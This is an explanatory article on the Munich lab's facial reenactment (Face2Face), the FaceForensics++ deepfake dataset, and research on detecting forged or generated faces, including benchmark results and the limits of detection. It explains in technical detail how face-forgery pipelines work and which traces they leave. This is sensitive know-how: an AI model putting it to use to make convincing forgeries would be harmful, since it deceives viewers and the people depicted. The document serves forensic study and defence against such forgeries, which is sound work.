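# Matthias Nießner's lab in Munich: facial reenactment, FaceForensics++ and deepfake detection

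## Face2Face: controlling a face in an existing video

Matthias Nießner is a computer scientist who heads the Visual Computing Lab at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The lab turns ordinary camera footage into digital copies of rooms, objects and people. Nießner and his co-workers have written programs that alter a person's face in a video, and they have also built datasets and programs for detecting such alterations. The altered videos are usually called *deepfakes*. Strictly, a deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person made or altered with machine learning, though people use the word loosely for any convincing face forgery.

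Nießner, born in 1986, studied at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and submitted a doctoral thesis in 2013 on drawing smooth surfaces with graphics hardware. He then spent four years at Stanford University as a visiting assistant professor and moved to TUM in 2017, according to TUM's profile page *Prof. Dr. Matthias Nießner*. He is also a principal investigator (research group leader) at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which the city's two large universities, TUM and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, run together. The centre began in August 2018 as one of six national centres for artificial intelligence and now has permanent federal and Bavarian funding, according to TUM's *Munich Center for Machine Learning*. MCML's *About* page lists more than 70 principal investigators and associates. Nießner also co-founded Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-generated video presenters,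 according to MCML's *Matthias Nießner Co-Founds AI Startup Synthesia* (2026).

Face2Face, the program Nießner demonstrated on the American talk show *Jimmy Kimmel Live*, is older than his Munich lab. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2016) presented it at a computer vision conference in June of that year. Justus Thies and Marc Stamminger worked in Erlangen, Michael Zollhöfer and Christian Theobalt at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and Nießner was still at Stanford. By 2018 Thies had joined Nießner at TUM, so two of the program's five creators were in Munich. The technique suited the new lab's long-term aim, which the Niessner Lab's *News* page describes as creating digital replicas "visually indistinguishable from the real world", captured if possible with a webcam or a phone.

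### Reenactment and face swap

Facial reenactment involves two people. The *source* moves their face in front of a camera, and the *target* appears in an existing video. The program changes the target's expressions to match the source's but keeps the target's identity. A face swap instead replaces one person's face in a video with another's. *HeadOn* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2018), which describes a later system from the same group, makes the same distinction. Reenactment can change what someone appears to say in a scene they were really in, while a face swap can put them in a scene they took no part in.

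Before 2016, some facial reenactment methods were slow and needed the whole video in advance. A 2015 system by Thies, Nießner and others ran live but relied on a camera that measures depth, so it couldn't use footage from the internet. Face2Face also ran live, but needed only ordinary colour video of both the person supplying the expressions and the person whose face was being changed. Its target clips came from YouTube and included appearances by Barack Obama, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump.

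### A face as 236 numbers

Underneath the program lies a parametric face model: a 3D face described by a short list of numbers. Zielonka, Kirschstein and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build Digital Humans?*, a survey that Nießner and Thies co-wrote, explain how researchers build one. They take a template mesh, a surface of small triangles, and fit it to many 3D scans of real people, so that the same corner of the same triangle always lies on, say, the tip of the nose. A statistical procedure then finds the main ways in which the scans differ from one another. The mesh in Face2Face has 53,000 corners, or vertices, and 106,000 triangles. Two equations describe it:

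shape = a + S·α + X·δ

skin = b + R·β

Here a is the average face, with three coordinates for every vertex, and b is the average skin reflectance, which is the colour of the skin apart from the light that falls on it. The list α holds 80 identity coefficients. Each multiplies one column of the table S, and a column describes how all 53,000 vertices move. For example, one column might broaden the jaw and flatten the cheeks. The list δ holds 76 expression coefficients, which work the same way with the table X to open the mouth or raise the brows. Another 80 coefficients, β, adjust the skin. When every coefficient is zero, the model is the average person at rest.

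Storing the position of each vertex separately would take about 159,000 numbers, while the model needs 156 for shape and expression together, plus 80 for skin. This reduction makes live tracking feasible, but keeping identity and expression in separate lists matters even more, because it allows reenactment to keep the target's α and β and change only δ. A face swap would keep δ and change the other two. Ten years on, expression and pose codes from such models are still the most common way to animate a digital human, as Zielonka and colleagues found in their comparison of current methods.

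To turn the model into a picture, the program also needs the position of the head, the properties of the camera and the lighting. Face2Face approximates the lighting with nine smooth mathematical functions, assuming that skin is perfectly matt and the light comes from far away.

### From webcam to altered video

Face2Face first estimates the target's identity. A single image isn't enough for this, because a wide mouth at rest and a narrow mouth in a smile can look alike from the front. Face2Face therefore takes six keyframes from the target video and solves for all of them together. Identity, skin and camera must be the same in all six, while head position, expression and lighting may vary. This takes about 20 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the number of keyframes. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2019) make clear in *Face2Face*, a later version of the paper for the magazine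 *Communications of the ACM*, that the source's face goes through the same fitting.

After that the program follows both faces frame by frame. It renders the model, compares the result with the real image, adjusts the coefficients and repeats. The quantity it tries to make as small as possible is a weighted sum:

E = 1 × colour error + 10 × landmark error + 0.000025 × implausibility

The colour error is the average difference between rendered and real pixels over the visible part of the face. Face2Face averages the differences without squaring them, so that a few badly wrong pixels, such as those where a strand of hair crosses the cheek, cannot dominate the fit. With colour alone, the search can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but still wrong, so the program also uses a landmark error. A separate tracker detects points such as the corners of the mouth, and the program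 measures how far the matching vertices land from them, giving more weight to points detected with higher confidence. The last term divides each coefficient by its normal spread in the population, squares the results and adds them up, which penalises grotesque faces. The three weights do not rank the terms by importance, because each term has its own unit.

This problem is hard to solve 30 times a second. The solver replaces it with a series of simpler least-squares problems, which the graphics card can solve for many pixels in parallel. It takes eight such steps per frame, starting each frame from the previous frame's answer.

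To transfer the expression, the program works out how each triangle of the source's face has stretched and turned from its neutral position. It then looks for the 76 target coefficients that deform the target's triangles as similarly as possible from the target's own neutral position. Copying δ directly would ignore differences in how people smile and in their faces at rest. Most of the arithmetic does not depend on the frame, so the program does it once beforehand and only has to solve a system of 76 equations with 76 unknowns during the performance.

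Face2Face handles the inside of the mouth separately because its face model is a surface without teeth or a tongue. Earlier systems pasted in the source's mouth or drew a generic set of teeth, and both looked wrong on the target. Face2Face instead searches the target's footage for a frame with a similar mouth, comparing head rotation, expression coefficients, distances between landmarks and image texture. To save time, it sorts the footage beforehand into ten groups and compares the desired expression with only one representative of each. The best match may differ sharply from the mouth in the previous output frame and cause flicker, so the program looks for an in-between frame that resembles both and blends towards it.

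Finally, Face2Face adjusts the brightness of the retrieved mouth to match the lighting of the current frame, then layers the mouth and the rendered face over the original video. The hair, neck, background and head movement stay as the camera recorded them. No stage uses a neural network, so Face2Face is a deepfake mainly in the loose sense of the word.

### Speed and accuracy

Face2Face ran at 27.6, 28.1 and 28.4 frames a second in three test sequences, slightly below the webcam's 30. It ran on a desktop computer that consumers could buy in 2016, with an Nvidia Titan X graphics card and an Intel Core i7 processor. In the first sequence, tracking took 22.06 milliseconds, expression transfer 3.98 and rendering the output 10.19, for a total of 36.23 milliseconds a frame. Landmark detection (5.97 milliseconds) and the mouth search (1.90) do not count towards the total because the main processor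 handles them while the graphics card does the rest. The webcam and its connections added a delay of about three frames, roughly a tenth of a second.

Face2Face needed little footage of the target. It produced 1,436 frames of new performance from one clip of 286 frames, about ten seconds at the webcam's rate.

Thies and colleagues wanted the changes to be "virtually impossible to notice", but they ran no test with viewers. They did measure accuracy by having a person reenact a video of themselves, so that the output could be compared with the real video. The program could take mouths only from the first 1,093 frames of the 2,186-frame video. In that half, the output differed from the real video by an average displacement of 0.33 pixels. In the second half, where the program had to reuse mouths from the first, the error rose to 0.42 pixels. Both errors are small, but they come from one video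 and from the easiest pairing, since source and target have the same face and the same way of smiling. The test is better evidence of how well the tracking and rendering work than of how well expressions transfer from one person to another.

### Limits, and the traces they leave

Face2Face lists several conditions under which its method fails or degrades. Hard shadows, shiny highlights, and beards or long hair that cover part of the face cause errors. The 76 expression coefficients leave out wrinkles and other fine detail. If the target video is very short, or the target hardly moves, there are too few mouth images to choose from and the mouth starts to jump.

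A forgery detector, a program that labels an image or video as real or fake, could exploit each of these flaws, because Face2Face replaces only part of the frame and leaves the genuine part beside it for comparison. Nine smooth lighting functions cannot reproduce the sharp edge of a hard shadow that falls across the forehead and down one cheek, so the edge may blur or break off where the rendered face begins. With a beard, Face2Face must join the model's smooth skin surface to hairs that stick out in front of it. Missing wrinkles leave the face smoother than the neck below it. Over several frames, the mouth can reveal the forgery by repeating images or changing suddenly, and a mixture of two retrieved mouths may be blurrier than either.

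People nod and pause as they talk, but in a Face2Face video the head keeps the rhythm of the original speech while the mouth follows different speech. Two years later, Thies and colleagues gave this as a reason why reenacted expressions "often seem out-of-place". Unlike a blurred edge, this mismatch is a clue that better rendering would not remove.

None of this shows that a detector would succeed. The 2016 Face2Face paper did not include one, and video compression is most likely to destroy the faintest of these traces. The group later took up detection, using Face2Face to produce fakes for training detectors.

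The lab's methods soon went beyond these limits. *HeadOn* (2018) added control of the head, upper body and gaze, and *Neural Voice Puppetry* (2020) drove a target's face from sound alone, according to the Niessner Lab's publication list. More recent work builds a complete 3D head, or avatar, from many small soft-edged blobs of colour instead of editing an existing video. *Avat3r* (2025) does this from four phone pictures. *FlexAvatar* (Kirschstein, Giebenhain and Nießner, 2025) does it from a single portrait within minutes, but the portrait's lighting stays fixed in the result. *Head Avatars with Dynamic Explicit Hair* (2026) models the moving strands of hair that Face2Face had to avoid.

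## FaceForensics++: a dataset and test for detecting altered faces

A program needs many examples to learn to recognise altered faces, and at the end of 2018 researchers had few. One dataset held 620 deepfake videos of 43 people. The most extensive general collection, from the American standards agency NIST, had about 500 forged videos. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *Spotting fake videos with artificial intelligence* (2019), researchers had been making such material by hand with editing software.

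Nießner's lab already had a program, Face2Face, that could forge videos automatically. For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) ran it and three other forgery programs on 1,000 real videos. Their dataset contains 4,000 fake videos, with more than 1.8 million altered frames, and the originals, which forensic researchers call pristine videos. It extends a preliminary dataset from 2018.

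Andreas Rössler, Thies and Nießner worked at TUM, Davide Cozzolino and Luisa Verdoliva at the University of Naples Federico II, and Christian Riess at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Their funders included Google, the European Research Council, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. DARPA wanted automatic checks of images and videos because, according to its *media forensics* page, the contest "currently favors the manipulator". The same DARPA programme sponsored a deepfake detection project described on the *DISCOVER* page of GRIP, an image-processing group in Naples.

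Another funder, the AI Foundation, wanted to give everyone a personal AI and to protect people from fakes. Its non-profit arm was building a detection tool called Reality Defender, according to the foundation's *An Exciting Partnership With The Technical University of Munich* (2019). The foundation also made a browser plugin that scanned the images and videos users came across for signs of manipulation.

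### Choosing the videos

In early trials, all the forgery programs failed or left obvious flaws unless the target faced the camera almost directly. The team therefore searched YouTube for videos with tags such as "newscaster", "interview" and "video blog", at a resolution of at least 480 lines. A face detector tracked the largest face in each video, and the team then manually excluded clips in which something covered the face. This left 1,000 clips of at least 280 frames each, with a total of 509,914 frames. The clips came from 977 YouTube videos, according to a copy of the project's code page at Ecosyste.ms.

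The screening made convincing fakes possible, but it also left few clips with turned heads or hands in front of faces. Detectors trained on the dataset therefore get few examples of either, though both are common in ordinary video.

### Four ways to alter a face

Each forgery program takes a source video and a target video. For the face swaps, the team paired people of the same gender whose faces took up a similar area of the picture.

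*FaceSwap* works without machine learning. It finds facial landmarks, fits a simple 3D face model to them and covers the model with the image of the source's face. It then draws the result over the target's face, blends the edges and corrects the colour. It runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

*DeepFakes* is a face-swapping program that spread through online forums and whose name people now use for the whole category. It uses autoencoders, which consist of an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that code. DeepFakes trains one encoder on both the source and the target person, but a separate decoder for each. The shared encoder has to describe things that both faces have in common, such as a pose or a smile, while each decoder learns to draw one person. To make a fake, the program encodes the target's face and rebuilds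 it with the source's decoder, which draws the source's face in the target's pose. It then blends this face into the frame.

The version in FaceForensics++ worked on faces only 64 pixels square, so a large face in a sharp video would lose detail. It needed 200,000 training steps for each pair of videos. Because this took so long, the team also released the trained models, so other researchers can use them to make more fakes of the same people.

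*Face2Face* transferred the source's expressions as it had in 2016, except that it now chose its keyframes automatically.

*NeuralTextures* is a newer reenactment method from the same group. In ordinary computer graphics, a texture is a flat picture wrapped around a 3D surface to give each point a colour. *Deferred Neural Rendering* (Thies, Zollhöfer and Nießner, 2019) replaces each colour with 16 numbers that have no fixed meaning, and a neural network learns to turn these numbers into an image. During training, Face2Face's tracker finds where each point of the face appears in every frame of the target's video, and the program adjusts the texture and the network together until they reproduce those frames. To forge an expression, the program deforms the 3D face to match the source, and the network renders the result.

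The network learns from real footage of one person, so it can capture that person's peculiarities and hide errors in the 3D model. It drew a frame in about 4 milliseconds, compared with 10 for Face2Face. But it has to be trained again for every target, which took 650 frames for Emmanuel Macron and 2,400 for Barack Obama. For FaceForensics++, the team altered only the mouth region. They trained three models for each fake and kept the one that looked best, which may help explain why NeuralTextures fakes were so hard to spot.

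Half of the forgery methods, then, came from the researchers who were building the detector.

### Quality levels and access

Social networks compress uploaded videos, so the team stored every video at three quality levels. *Raw* videos have no added compression, although YouTube had already compressed the originals. The other two levels use H.264, a common video format. *HQ* videos have light compression that viewers can hardly see (a compression setting of 23), and *LQ* videos have strong compression (a setting of 40).

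The team then divided the videos into 720 for training, 140 for validation (choosing between versions of a detector) and 140 for the final test.

Researchers have to apply for access and may use the material only for non-commercial research and teaching (Technical University of Munich, *FaceForensics, FaceForensics++, and DeepFakes Detection Dataset*). About 200 institutions were using it by June 2019. That September, Dufour and Gully announced in *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research* (2019) that Google was adding thousands of deepfakes to the download. To make them, Google had filmed paid actors who consented to the use of their faces.

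### How well people spot the fakes

To provide a human baseline for detectors, the team tested 204 people, most of them computer science students. Each participant saw 60 still images, half of them real. Each image disappeared after two, four or six seconds, and the participant then judged whether it was real or fake. The team limited the viewing time to imitate a glance at social media, but the length of the limit made no significant difference.

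Participants gave the right answer for 68.7% of raw images, 66.6% of HQ images and 58.7% of LQ images, where guessing would score 50%. On raw images they recognised 77.6% of DeepFakes forgeries and 76.1% of FaceSwap forgeries, but only 49.6% of Face2Face forgeries and 32.3% of NeuralTextures forgeries. A face swap changes who is in the picture, while reenactment may only move the lips. Still images also don't show the mismatch between head movement and speech that can reveal a Face2Face video as fake.

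Participants tended to answer "real" when unsure, so a score of 32.3% does not mean they did worse than guessing. They were still somewhat more likely to suspect a NeuralTextures image than a real one, since they called only 21.8% of the real raw images fake. Strong compression removed nearly all of that difference. On LQ images, they called 39.1% of the NeuralTextures images and 37.9% of the real ones fake.

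*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which examined nine studies of deepfake face images, also found that untrained people often do little better than chance at detecting high-quality fakes.

### The detector

The detector first finds the face with Face2Face's tracker and cuts out an area 1.3 times as large as the face. A neural network called XceptionNet then labels the cropped image real or fake. It classifies each frame separately, so, like the human participants, it makes no use of movement.

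Chollet (2016) designed the Xception network at Google to recognise what is in a photograph. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small filters over the image to map where certain patterns occur. Later layers combine these into larger patterns. An ordinary convolution searches across neighbouring pixels and all the maps at once, whereas Xception first filters each map separately and then combines the maps at each pixel. It has 36 convolutional layers and about 22.9 million adjustable numbers. The older network it outperformed had slightly more of these numbers, so Xception's advantage came from using them better.

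Rössler and colleagues started with a version of XceptionNet already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer with a new one that has two outputs, real and fake. They trained only this layer for three passes through the data, then the whole network for up to 15 more. They gave real images extra weight because the dataset has about four fakes for every original.

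The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, with real and fake images weighted equally. All the programs were trained on the four forgery methods together, and all except the whole-image version of XceptionNet took only the face as input.

| Who or what judged the images | Raw | HQ | LQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 68.69 | 66.57 | 58.73 |
| Hand-designed pixel statistics | 97.63 | 70.97 | 55.98 |
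| MesoNet, a small network for detecting altered faces | 95.23 | 83.10 | 70.47 |
| XceptionNet, whole image | 82.01 | 74.78 | 70.52 |
| XceptionNet, cropped face | 99.26 | 95.73 | 81.00 |

On raw video, even the hand-designed method is nearly perfect. It filters out everything but fine detail, then counts patterns in groups of four neighbouring pixels. Compression discards that detail first, and on LQ images the method does worse than people. XceptionNet loses much less accuracy, which the team attributes to the network's size and its earlier training on photographs.

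Cropping each frame to the face raises XceptionNet's accuracy by 17 percentage points on raw images, 21 on HQ and 10 on LQ. Without cropping, the program must resize the whole frame to fit the network, which probably blurs the traces of alteration in the face.

The amount of training data matters most when compression is strong. With only ten training videos, XceptionNet reached 92.8% on raw images but 67.7% on HQ and 60.6% on LQ, barely better than the human participants. With 300 videos it reached 98.9%, 92.7% and 76.0%. Using all 720 added another five points on LQ and almost nothing on raw, so an even larger dataset might have helped with compressed video.

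These results are strong evidence that the network beats untrained people on this kind of material. The human participants were students, so the test can't support the statement in TUM's press release that the software outperforms "experienced experts". The release also gives 78% as the detector's accuracy on compressed video, a figure that predates the addition of NeuralTextures in August 2019. The published percentages are also somewhat less precise than they appear, because the test used 100 frames from each video. Frames from one video share the same person, camera and lighting, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated images.

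The team also trained XceptionNet to identify which program made each fake, with "pristine" as the label for unaltered images. It classified 99.0% of raw images and 80.5% of LQ images correctly. Each program evidently leaves its own traces, and a detector that has learned those traces may miss a fake made in another way. *Deferred Neural Rendering* gives the same warning.

### The hidden test

Researchers elsewhere can test their detectors on another 1,000 images, for which the Technical University of Munich (TUM) keeps the correct answers secret. The team collected 1,000 new videos and altered some of them with the same four programs. It resized and compressed the videos in various undisclosed ways, then picked one difficult frame from each by hand. Entrants label every image "fake" or "real" and upload the list. TUM makes them wait two weeks before submitting again, so that they can't find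 the answers by trial and error.

XceptionNet's accuracy fell to 70.1%. It still detected most fakes, from 80.7% of those made with NeuralTextures to 96.4% of those made with DeepFakes, but it recognised only 52.4% of real images as real.

The team did not publish how many images of each kind the test contains, but the percentages fit 500 real images and 500 fakes, of which 110 came from DeepFakes, 137 from Face2Face, 103 from FaceSwap and 150 from NeuralTextures. If this inferred split is right, XceptionNet detected 439 of the fakes but also labelled 238 real images as fake, so 35% of the 677 images it labelled fake were real.

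That share would be far higher on a website where most images are real. It depends on the proportion of images that are fake (p), the proportion of fakes the detector catches (c) and the proportion of real images it wrongly labels fake (f).

share of "fake" verdicts that are correct = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

On the hidden test, XceptionNet caught 87.8% of fake images and wrongly flagged 47.6% of real ones. If it kept those rates on 100,000 images, of which 1% were fake, it would catch 878 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag 47,124 of the 99,000 real images. About 98% of its "fake" verdicts would then be wrong.

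The hidden test probably exaggerates the problem for everyday images. People had chosen its frames for their difficulty. The test images also varied in quality, but the team entered the version of XceptionNet trained on LQ video, which had already mislabelled about a quarter of the real images in the ordinary LQ test. When the tracker found no face, the program labelled the image "fake" by default. This caused false alarms on real images and counted fakes the detector had never examined as correct detections.

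Later entrants did much better. The highest score on the Technical University of Munich's *FaceForensics Benchmark* page is 97.3%, from an entry that recognised 99.2% of the real images. Based on the inferred split between real and fake images, it caught 477 fakes and raised only four false alarms. Yet if 1% of images were fake, about 45% of its "fake" verdicts would be wrong, though this estimate is rough because it rests on those four false alarms. The problem persists in newer detectors for AI-generated images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a combination of several detectors and calculated that nine in ten of its alerts would be false if 1% of images were fake.

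*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), which describes a later collection of deepfakes, suggests that the real proportion of fakes may be much lower, at less than one for every million real videos. At one in a million, even the leading entry's error rate would produce about 8,000 false alarms for each fake.

A detector can still be useful if people apply it where fakes are more likely or more harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends checking at high-stakes moments, such as before a large money transfer, when a false alarm may require only a phone call to confirm the request.

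## Detecting forgeries made by methods the detector has not seen

Each forgery method leaves its own traces, so a detector may miss fakes made by a method it was not trained on.

*ForensicTransfer* (Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, 2018), by the same six researchers as FaceForensics++, had already measured how well a detector works on forgeries made by a method it has not seen. They trained XceptionNet on real videos and Face2Face forgeries, then tested it on FaceSwap forgeries of the same originals. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 50.2%, no better than guessing. Both tests used the same originals and compression, so the change of forgery program must explain nearly all of the drop.

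The team repeated the test with other pairs of methods. ProGAN, CycleGAN, StyleGAN, StarGAN and Glow are programs that generate or transform whole images, while inpainting programs fill in a missing part of an image. The table shows the percentage of images that XceptionNet and the team's own detector, ForensicTransfer, each classified correctly.

| Known method → unseen method | XceptionNet, known | XceptionNet, unseen | ForensicTransfer, known | ForensicTransfer, unseen |
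|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN → CycleGAN | 100.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| CycleGAN → StyleGAN | 99.9 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 90.5 |
| StarGAN → Glow | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 82.1 |
| One inpainting program → another | 100.0 | 51.1 | 99.8 | 70.6 |
| Face2Face → FaceSwap | 98.1 | 50.2 | 94.5 | 72.6 |

An older network that uses only fine pixel noise beat ForensicTransfer on unseen FaceSwap videos, scoring 77.8%. But it scored only 79.8% on the Face2Face videos it was trained to recognise.

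### Adapting to a new method from a few examples

ForensicTransfer first filters out everything in the image except fine detail. An autoencoder then compresses the result into 128 small maps and rebuilds it from them. Half of the maps are reserved for real images and half for fakes. The average strength of each half gives two numbers, r for real and f for fake, and the detector labels the image fake if f is larger than r. During training it tries to minimise

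loss = 0.1 × rebuilding error + activation error

For a real image the activation error is |r − 1| + |f|, which is zero when r is 1 and f is 0. For a fake, the targets are r = 0 and f = 1. The rebuilding error forces the maps to keep information that is useless for spotting the known forgery but may help detect others. The fixed targets keep the real images in a tight cluster, so an unfamiliar fake is more likely to fall outside it. Ordinary training only pushes the two groups apart and lets each spread.

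The team then continued training on a few fakes from the new method. One example was enough for Glow. Detection accuracy reached 90% with two examples from the unseen inpainting program and passed 90% with four from CycleGAN. Face swaps were harder, but with 100 FaceSwap examples ForensicTransfer and XceptionNet both passed 90%, and XceptionNet was almost as accurate as ForensicTransfer.

Someone has to notice that a new method exists, collect its output and label it correctly before the detector can adapt. Varied training data reduces this dependence. After training on StarGAN and Glow images together, ForensicTransfer classified 92.3% of CycleGAN images correctly without training on any, compared with 77.3% after training on StarGAN alone and 83.7% on Glow alone.

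### Checking how a person moves

*ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector built without any sample fakes. The detector compares a suspect video with genuine footage of the person it appears to show and tests whether the movements in the two match.

ID-Reveal, like Face2Face, begins with a parametric face model, which describes each frame with 62 numbers: 40 for face shape, 10 for expression and 12 for head position. A neural network then converts each run of 51 frames, about two seconds of video, into a code of 128 numbers. The team trained this network on real videos of 5,120 people, so that clips of the same person receive similar codes and clips of different people receive distant ones.

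A network trained this way might rely on the shape of the face, which facial reenactment leaves unchanged. The team therefore added a second network that combines one person's face shape with another's expressions, and trained the first network to reject the results. The second network works on one frame at a time, so it can imitate a person's appearance but not how their face moves. The first network therefore has to rely on movement to reject its output.

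ID-Reveal checks a video by finding the smallest distance between the video's codes and those of the reference footage. If that distance exceeds a fixed threshold, the program labels the video fake.

The team tested ID-Reveal on Google's videos of paid actors, to which they added 320 reenactments made with Face2Face and NeuralTextures. They compared it with the winner of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which was trained on about 100,000 fake videos, mostly face swaps. On reenactments, the winner scored 55.8% at HQ and 49.4% at LQ, while ID-Reveal scored 75.6% and 81.8%. On face swaps, the winner led at HQ, 91.8% to 84.8%, but fell to 61.9% at LQ, where ID-Reveal scored 78.1%. Strong compression destroys fine pixel traces but leaves head and mouth movements visible.

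ID-Reveal can be used only when the person the video is supposed to show is known and good footage of that person is available. Google's actors had each recorded between 9 and 16 genuine videos, and the choice of footage affected the results considerably. The team measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real video. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For reenactments of actors talking in a kitchen, ID-Reveal's AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.995 depending on the reference video, and the best reference had the greatest variety of movement.

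The method also did worse than an ordinary detector on Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps, scoring 71.6% at HQ against 77.2% for XceptionNet trained on FaceForensics++. A small test with YouTube videos of the actor Nicolas Cage suggests that imitation is another weakness. ID-Reveal detected all four ordinary deepfakes of Cage and one that used a comedian imitating him, but the imitation brought the fake much closer to the real Cage.

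The approach suits politicians and film stars, who appear in hours of public video. It is much less useful for a private person with a few clips online, and useless when nobody knows who is in the video.

### Treating fakes as anomalies

ID-Reveal became part of a wider project that Luisa Verdoliva of Naples led at TUM's Institute for Advanced Study, with Nießner as host. According to TUM's *Toward more general deepfake detection through anomaly-based analysis*, the project's detectors learn only from authentic material and treat anything that departs from it as suspicious. A later version of ID-Reveal also checks the voice. Another program, Noiseprint++, looks for the invisible pattern that a camera's internal processing leaves in a photograph, because editing may disturb that pattern. It learned from pictures taken with more than 1,000 camera models and is now part of a verification tool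 for journalists.

*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) uses a method from file compression to detect images that a program has generated from scratch. A lossless coder shrinks a picture without discarding any information. It predicts each pixel from a smaller version of the picture and from neighbouring pixels, then uses few bits for values it rated as probable and many for those it rated as improbable. If the coder was trained only on real photographs, a generated picture should contain more improbable values.

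The detector cannot use the number of bits alone, because a photograph of a crowd always costs more to store than one of a blue sky. It therefore subtracts the cost that the coder expected:

gap = −log P(actual value) − expected cost

expected cost = −Σ P(k) · log P(k)

P(k) is the probability the coder gave to value k, and the sum runs over all possible values. Suppose the coder gives a pixel a one-half chance of being light grey and a one-quarter chance each of being mid-grey or dark grey. With logarithms to base 2, these values take 1, 2 and 2 bits to encode, and the expected length is 1.5 bits. In real photographs, where light grey turns up half the time, the gap between actual and expected length averages zero. If a generator produced the three greys equally often, the average length would be 1.67 bits and the average gap 0.17 bits.

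The detector averages the gap over the whole picture, does the same for a half-size copy, and measures the difference between the two averages. Across 30 test sets, its average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the best of ten rival detectors. Its main advantage was consistency, since its lowest AUC was 0.65, while that rival fell to 0.51 on one set.

The coder never trained on fakes, but the researchers did look at fakes while designing the detector. Images from one generator, GLIDE, tended to take fewer bits to encode than expected, so they adjusted the score to count that as suspicious too. The score could still miss images from a future generator if they differ from real photographs in a way it doesn't measure, or barely differ at all.

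The method is also limited to images that are synthetic throughout, so it isn't designed for a real video with an altered mouth. It may fail on pictures that a website has resized or heavily compressed, and many suspicious images reach fact-checkers in that form.

Developers still train some detectors on labelled fakes. Fraunhofer SIT's *Deepfake-Detektor enttarnt Betrüger in Echtzeit* (October 2026) announced one such detector for live video calls. Its accuracy depends on lighting and connection quality.

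### Tests on deepfakes from real circulation

Researchers usually make the fakes in their test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people found online in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used by journalists and fact-checkers, and some came from posts flagged on X. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the material by tracing original sources and looking for signs such as lips out of step with speech, and left out anything they couldn't classify.

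Three freely available video detectors did badly:

| Detector | AUC on earlier test sets | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The fall averages about 41%, although the paper's abstract gives 50%. For the last column, the researchers trained each detector on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the rest. The best commercial video detector reached an AUC of 0.79 and classified 78% of videos correctly. Chandra and colleagues estimated from the agreement between their labellers that at least 90% should be possible.

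The collection is probably harder to classify than ordinary social media videos, since users often submitted videos because they couldn't tell whether the footage was real. It also includes kinds of fakes the detectors were not built for. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos where only some faces were fake, and detectors also performed poorly when an object or a body had been altered.

A more recent test, *CivicBench* (2026), found similar results for AI-generated political videos. No previously published detector exceeded an AUC of 0.805, and the best of them caught only 39.4% of the fakes when the threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. A detector with a respectable AUC can therefore perform poorly at the threshold someone would actually use. Another detector in the comparison, Tau-Anchor, caught 77.9% at the same setting.

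### FaceForensics++ as a test and as training data

Seven years after its release, FaceForensics++ is still "the most widely used dataset" for evaluating deepfake detectors, according to *AdaForensics* (2026). But Chandra and colleagues call its forgery techniques outdated, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) prefers tests on circulating material to "saturated academic sets", where detectors have little room to improve.

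Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that FaceForensics++ gave the field both its standard format and too narrow an idea of the danger. Of 389 papers on detecting particular threats, 71% dealt with face swaps and talking-head videos of public figures. Only one was mainly about sexual images that people make of classmates or acquaintances. Raza counts these images and voice-cloning scams among the main harms that deepfakes have caused. The 71% somewhat overstates the mismatch, because a program that detects face swaps of politicians may also detect those of classmates. But progress on FaceForensics++ would not help anyone detect a cloned voice on a phone call.

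FaceForensics++ is largely no longer useful for measuring progress. *Lightweight Complementary-Cue Fusion for Robust Video Face Forgery Detection* (2026) trained Xception on the dataset's HQ videos and obtained an AUC of 0.98 on FaceForensics++, but 0.69 on the second version of Celeb-DF. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained a newer detector, GenD, on the same data. It scored 0.98 to 0.99 on FaceForensics++ and 0.93 to 0.95 on Celeb-DF. Differences in testing may account for part of the gap on Celeb-DF, since the ID-Reveal team had measured 0.88 for Xception there. Even so, the detectors' nearly equal scores on FaceForensics++ don't show which one is better at detecting unseen forgeries.

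GenD is also the best argument for keeping FaceForensics++ as training data. It starts with a large network already trained on ordinary images and uses FaceForensics++ to adjust only 0.03% of the network's parameters. Its three versions averaged an AUC of 0.91 to 0.92 across 14 other datasets released between 2019 and 2025. Their lowest scores were 0.78 to 0.79, on the 2025 dataset DeepSpeak v2.

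Training on newer datasets did not give better results. In a follow-up study, *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026), Yermakov, Cech and colleagues trained one network on several datasets in turn and tested it on the others. It averaged 0.89 after training on FaceForensics++, 0.75 after Celeb-DF++ (2025) and 0.68 after DeepSpeak v2. One likely advantage of FaceForensics++ is that it pairs every fake with its original. Both show the same person and background, so a detector has to find the alteration itself.

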